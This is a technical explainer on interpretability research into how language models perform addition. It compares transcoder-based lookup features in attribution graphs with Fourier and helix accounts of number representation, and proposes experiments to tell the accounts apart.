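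Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B, B activating C, and C raising the score of a token. If we push A below zero and B reads from the chosen layer or an earlier one, B's input has to fall as the graph predicts, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. So a fall in B is not evidence for the graph. The effects on C and on the token are better tests, because they can depend on what the original model does after the chosen layer.

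In the graph for 36+59, "ends in 6" feeds "_6 + _9" directly through attention. When researchers suppressed "ends in 6", "_6 + _9" dropped and the last digit of Haiku's answer changed. The direct connection may have nearly guaranteed the drop, but it did not guarantee the change in the answer.

To test their graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues also removed each feature in turn for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ordered all the effects correctly.

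Researchers applied the same disturbance to the original 18-layer model and to its substitute. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The two models diverged further with each layer. The largest transcoders matched the direction of the changes slightly less well than smaller ones, so adding features does not fix the mismatch.

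Even when an intervention changes the answer predictably, it mainly tests what a feature writes, not what activates it. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" in the *Polymer* citation, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the two features must write different last digits in a form that Haiku can use. But a model that stored totals on circles could respond to the same vectors in the same way.

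Olah's toy network shows this limitation. If we subtracted the extra unit's contribution from the original network's output for the repeated list, all three 1s would become 0, as the transcoder predicts, even though the original network has no such unit. To find out whether a model itself detects pairs of digits, researchers have to examine its neurons.

### What do neurons show without a transcoder?

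Studies of neurons provide more evidence for sum features than for lookup features. Nikankin and colleagues' classification had no category for pairs of last digits, and the measurements in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* are of neurons that detect the last digit of the total. That paper also repeats one of Anthropic's case studies without a transcoder and gets similar results.

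The split neuron that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama is the closest thing to a lookup neuron. It combines a condition on the starting hour with a condition on the offset. But it works with remainders after division by 5, and it is no longer split when Llama adds written numbers.

These results can't rule out lookup neurons in Haiku, a different model whose weights Anthropic has not published. Ameisen and colleagues expect graphs made from raw neurons to be useful too, but their account of 36+59 relies on the transcoder.

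The researchers don't claim that the tool's features are the simplest way to divide up the calculation. They also suggest that some of the less important features with roughly periodic activity may be artefacts of the way the model represents numbers.

In August 2025, several of the same researchers went further in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint review by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because training a transcoder preserves information but not geometry. Their example is addition, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix but attribution graphs contain lookup features. The review also describes an attribution graph as an "execution trace", which can show how a model computes 57+39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

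### Can outsiders repeat the addition case?

Outsiders can't examine Haiku, but they can make similar graphs for other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Its examples showed Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B doing multi-step reasoning and using several languages. The library has since added models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and GPT-OSS 20B. Its listed demonstrations don't include addition.

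People can also make graphs on the website Neuronpedia without installing anything. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced that users could test those graphs with interventions too. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint review, and some may well be of sums, but the review's own examples are about capitals, opposites, grammar, rhymes and dates. Neuronpedia (2026) later added a tool that also traces attention, which could help explain how a model selects the numbers to add.

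Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* comes closest to a controlled comparison. In its task, GPT-2 Small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already explained how the model does this, using neurons that promote numbers above the starting year and suppress those below it, for many different starting years.

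Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model. Some of its features also promoted large numbers, but others were much narrower than the neurons. One affected the scores only when the starting year was 11, and another only for starting years from 6 to 14. Goodfire describes such features as "more like special-case lookups". According to the joint review, they probably result from how sparse transcoders are trained.

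This comparison is imperfect because Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt whose starting year was 11. In ordinary text, the feature for 11 was also active near many other numbers. Still, the result shows that a transcoder can produce narrow features for a task where researchers had found broader neurons.

Two works from 2026 come closer to repeating the addition case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses neurons rather than transcoder features, so it doesn't test whether another transcoder would contain the same lookup features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* made graphs for about 200 addition prompts, but its automatic labels rarely described an arithmetic mechanism. None of these works reports a transcoder feature like "_6 + _9" in Gemma, Llama or Qwen.

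Llama 3.2 1B would be a good model for testing directly whether the lookup table comes from the tool, because it has single tokens for numbers below 1,000. Gemma and Qwen receive numbers one digit at a time, so they might use a table of digit pairs for that reason instead. Researchers could train several transcoders on Llama with different penalties on activity and draw operand plots for their features. If broader patterns replaced the "_6 + _9" pattern as the penalty became weaker, the tool would be a likely source of the table. If the pattern remained, and some of Llama's own neurons also had it, the table would more likely come from the model.

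Such a test should need only modest compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a model twice that size would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI models.

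## Can lookup features, heuristics and circles describe the same computation?

A transcoder can turn smooth, periodic activity into separate features for separate cases. Researchers could therefore find "sum ends in 5" features in one model and circles in another even if both models added the same way. For features of the total, simple trigonometry converts one description into the other. Features for pairs of digits are harder to convert, and the accounts may actually disagree about them.

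### From circles to "sum ends in 5"

Suppose a model represents a total n on circles with periods 10, 5 and 2. A later unit can multiply the coordinates on these circles by fixed weights, add the results and compare them with a threshold. To build a unit for totals ending in 5, let m = n − 5 and use

score = (1 + 2 cos 36°m + 2 cos 72°m + cos 180°m) ÷ 10

The three cosines have periods 10, 5 and 2. All of them equal 1 when n ends in 5, and for every other ending at least one is negative.

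| Total ends in | 2 cos 36°m | 2 cos 72°m | cos 180°m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 or 6 | 1.62 | 0.62 | −1 | 0.22 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.62 | −1.62 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 or 8 | −0.62 | −1.62 | −1 | −0.22 |
| 1 or 9 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the unit is active on every total that ends in 5 and on no other. It doesn't have to subtract 5 from anything, because the same score equals

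(1 − 2 cos 36°n + 2 cos 72°n − cos 180°n) ÷ 10

which is just a weighted sum of coordinates the model already has. Units for most other endings need the sines as well. Ten units with different weights can read all ten endings from the same five coordinates.

In principle, the period-10 circle alone can identify totals ending in 5. Its cosine is 1 for those totals and 0.81 for totals ending in 4 or 6, so a threshold of 0.9 would separate them. But that gap is only about 10 per cent of the cosine's range. With all three periods, the gap between the score for the right ending and the next-highest score is about 46 per cent of the score's range, so the method tolerates much more noise.

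Some wrong endings have nonzero scores because the formula leaves out two waves, with periods of 2.5 and 3⅓. Adding both with a weight of 2 makes the score 1 for totals ending in 5 and 0 for all others. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a weighted sum of these five waves and a constant. Such a feature therefore always has a Fourier description, but the description is only informative if a few of the waves are enough.

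We can build a size feature in the same way from the period-100 circle. The cosine of 3.6° × (n − 92) is above 0.95 for totals from 87 to 97, so a threshold of 0.95 gives a "sum near 92" feature. This feature would also be active for totals from 187 to 197, unless the unit also takes input from the linear part of the helix.

The conversion also works in reverse. If the "sum ends in 5" feature writes the point at 180° on the period-10 circle, and the other nine features write the points for their own endings, their combined output is a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly describe the digits of ordinary decimal notation as a generalised helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

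### From waves to heuristics

Two studies of GPT-J looked at its neurons at different points. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the neurons' inputs, before the MLP's nonlinear function, while Nikankin and colleagues classified what the neurons do after it. The function acts roughly like a threshold, so it can turn a smooth wave with a period of 10 into a stripe at every tenth total. The same neuron could then be part of both a Fourier account and a "result ends in 5" heuristic.

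Two further results from GPT-J support this interpretation. Neurons with larger effects on the answer generally fitted the wave formula better, and neurons that mainly read the total at one period often promote answers with the same period, as a modulo heuristic should.

The match isn't complete. Nikankin and colleagues' list allows for remainders after division by 7, which would need a period the helix doesn't have. Searches for such detectors in Llama failed, however, which suggests that this matters little for addition. More seriously, Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that some of the top neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B have patterns unlike those in GPT-J, which they take as one sign that Llama may use modified methods.

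### How do Anthropic's researchers compare the accounts?

Ameisen and colleagues consider their work complementary to the helix study, because they start from the steps of the calculation and the helix study starts from how models represent numbers. They describe their features as "essentially high- and low-precision versions" of the Clock algorithm. In Haiku, the last-digit path is presumably the high-precision version and the size path the low-precision one.

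They also report that some of Haiku's important features have operand plots like those of GPT-J's neurons. A sum of waves followed by a threshold can reproduce the GPT-J plots. They don't claim that transcoder features are the simplest way to split up the calculation, so a shorter description using waves would not contradict their graph.

Other features are hard to describe in Fourier terms. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of features for operands or sums that begin with 9 or 95. Below 1,000, the numbers that begin with 9 are 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999. Each block is ten times as wide as the one before, so the pattern has no fixed period. Enough waves could reproduce it over a limited range, but the four periods of the helix could not. They also show a feature that promotes "simple numbers", including small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360.

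The researchers suggest that such features are consistent with the helix being only an approximation. This is plausible, but nobody has fitted the helix to Haiku, and these features may not explain the error in GPT-J. It is also unclear how much the features matter. Ameisen and colleagues list them among the important features in their graphs, but elsewhere report that features based on leading digits have little influence on addition.

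### Features as tiles on a curve

Another task that Haiku performs gives a stronger reason to expect both descriptions. To predict when a line will end in text with a fixed line width, the model keeps track of how many characters the line already contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how the model represents this count, using a crosscoder, which is related to the transcoder.

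The researchers found ten features for the character count, each active over a range of values. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two of them were active at once. The researchers then averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95 per cent of their variation. The ten features alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

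The features therefore tile the curve, as short straight pieces can approximate a bend. Mathematicians call a curve or surface of this kind a manifold. We can describe the count by listing the active features and their strengths, or by giving a position on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues treat both descriptions as true, but say the features impose a "complexity tax" because they break one simple object into many parts.

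The numbers in GPT-J also seem to lie on a continuous curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle with period 100 to the numbers below 100, leaving out those that end in 3. When they placed the missing numbers on the circle, each was roughly in the right place, with 93 between 89 and 95. A tool that looks for sparse features could divide such a curve into ranges such as "near 92". The circle for last digits has only ten distinct points, so each point could have its own feature.

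Gurnee and colleagues found features with very similar ranges in crosscoders of different sizes, although some split further according to the line width, so the tiles may not be an arbitrary product of the tool. They also explain ringing, a side effect of packing a curve into a few dimensions. Features for nearby counts point in similar directions, those further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those further still become similar again. In an idealised version, this happens because the model keeps only the strongest waves of a sharply peaked pattern. The small scores for wrong endings in the table above have the same cause.

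Periodic structure also turned into "ends in" features in one study. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal vector into features, whereas a transcoder imitates an MLP. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned features that were active every ten years, roughly one for each last digit, along with features for the decade. Haiku's circuit has the same division into last digit and rough size, although Llama was only representing years, not adding them.

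Bhalla and colleagues are less confident than Gurnee and colleagues that the tiles are stable. They argue that different training runs can divide the same curve in different, equally valid ways. On average, the autoencoders also used many more features than there are dimensions the curves occupy, and several features covered the same stretch of a curve.

They also warn that changing a single feature can push the model's internal vector off the curve. This might help explain why Haiku gave the strange answers 98 and 91 when researchers suppressed one of the last digits in 36+59.

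### Can circles replace the lookup table?

These results make it easy to treat sum features and the circles of the total as the same thing. Lookup features differ because they respond to the operands. 6+9 and 7+8 correspond to the same point on the total's circle, so a unit that depends only on that circle can't be active for one and inactive for the other.

However, a unit can compute a lookup feature from the operands' circles. It can add two scores like the one in the table, one that detects a first number ending in 6 and one that detects a second number ending in 9. The sum is 1.2 for 36+59 and at most 0.82 for any other pair of last digits, so a threshold of 1 gives a "_6 + _9" feature for this order of the operands.

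If the feature then writes the point for a total ending in 5, and 99 similar features do the same for the other pairs, the model has turned two operand circles into a circle for the total. The Clock algorithm is supposed to produce the same result, but here the model uses a table instead of multiplying waves. A model could therefore begin and end with circles and still use lookup features in between. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how GPT-J performs this middle step, so their evidence does not rule this out.

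A true Clock would use different units in the middle. One of the products it needs is

cos x · cos y = ½ cos(x + y) + ½ cos(x − y)

where x and y are the operands' angles. Half of this product depends on the total, and the other half depends on the difference between the operands. The second product in the Clock formula, sin x · sin y, removes the unwanted half. At period 10, a unit that computed cos x · cos y would be positive for 50 of the 100 pairs of last digits, whereas a lookup unit responds to only one or two.

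Gurnee and colleagues found a case in Haiku where a geometric operation did replace what looked like a lookup table. The model detects the end of a line by comparing the current character count with the line width. In terms of features, an attention head matched a feature for 35 to 50 characters so far with one for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, which resembles a table entry for a pair of ranges. The researchers examined the head's weights and found that it rotates the curve for counts relative to the curve for widths, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and that the same rotation works for every width.

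We can't assume Haiku adds 36 and 59 this way. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their entries, so it is well suited to matching curves. But the addition happens mainly in the MLPs, where the parallelogram constraint makes it harder to combine two operands in a single step.

### Predictions that would separate the accounts

Researchers can't distinguish between the accounts with most experiments on the total, because changing the total's circle also changes the sum features that read it. For instance, removing the period-2 part should make totals ending in 5 harder to tell from those ending in 4 or 6, whatever produced the circle. Researchers can separate the accounts only by changing the units that combine the operands.

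| Units removed | If the model has a table of digit pairs | If periodic neurons combine the operands |
|---|---|---|
| The units most specific to 6 + 9 | Wrong last digits mainly on the 200 sums with a 6 and a 9 | Errors on many other pairs too |
| A few units with period 2 | No small group should affect every pair | Answers one too high or too low across all pairs |

The accounts also differ on whether individual units can be interpreted on their own. In a bag of heuristics, each rule promotes the answers that fit it, so removing one should spread the model's probability more evenly across the answers that fit the remaining rules. Periodic neurons work as a group, so removing one could make the others promote a particular wrong answer.

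For example, the two arrows for a total of 22 on the period-5 circle together pointed to 144°. Removing the longer one leaves only the arrow at 90°, so the nearest remainder is 1 instead of 2. The answer should then shift towards totals such as 21, unless the other circles override the change.

Llama 3.1 8B would suit an experiment on these predictions, because researchers have already found its periodic neurons. The experiment could go as follows:

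1. Record every MLP neuron at "=" on all 10,000 sums, from the layers where the operands arrive up to layer 18.
2. For each neuron, test whether one or two pairs of last digits predict its activity better than a few waves in a, b, a + b and a − b do. Use new sums for the test.
3. Replace the neurons most specific to 6 + 9 with their average activity. In a separate run, do the same for a group with one period and a similar overall effect.
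4. Measure the accuracy of the last digit separately for all 100 pairs.

If removing the "6 + 9" neurons reduces accuracy only on that pair, they are lookup units. If it also reduces accuracy on 7 + 8 but not on 6 + 8, they respond to the total's last digit. If it reduces accuracy on 6 + 8 as well, they either depend on a single operand or follow a broader wave. Starting before layer 18 matters because Llama seems to combine the operands of written sums partly in earlier layers, where a small lookup table could feed the periodic neurons.

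Nobody seems to have published the effects of removing both heuristic neurons and lookup features from the same model. Nikankin and colleagues removed groups of heuristic neurons, but had no group for pairs of last digits. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "_6 + _9" in Haiku, but they describe the effect on only one written sum, so we don't know whether Haiku would still have answered 37+58 correctly.

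Feucht and colleagues provide the closest evidence for the circle account. When they removed Llama's two parity neurons, its answers became less precise, as we would expect if periodic neurons combine the operands. However, one of the two neurons is active only when both operands are even, and not when both are odd, although the sum is even in both cases. It therefore responds to the parity of each operand rather than the parity of the sum, which makes it a very coarse lookup unit as well as part of a circle.
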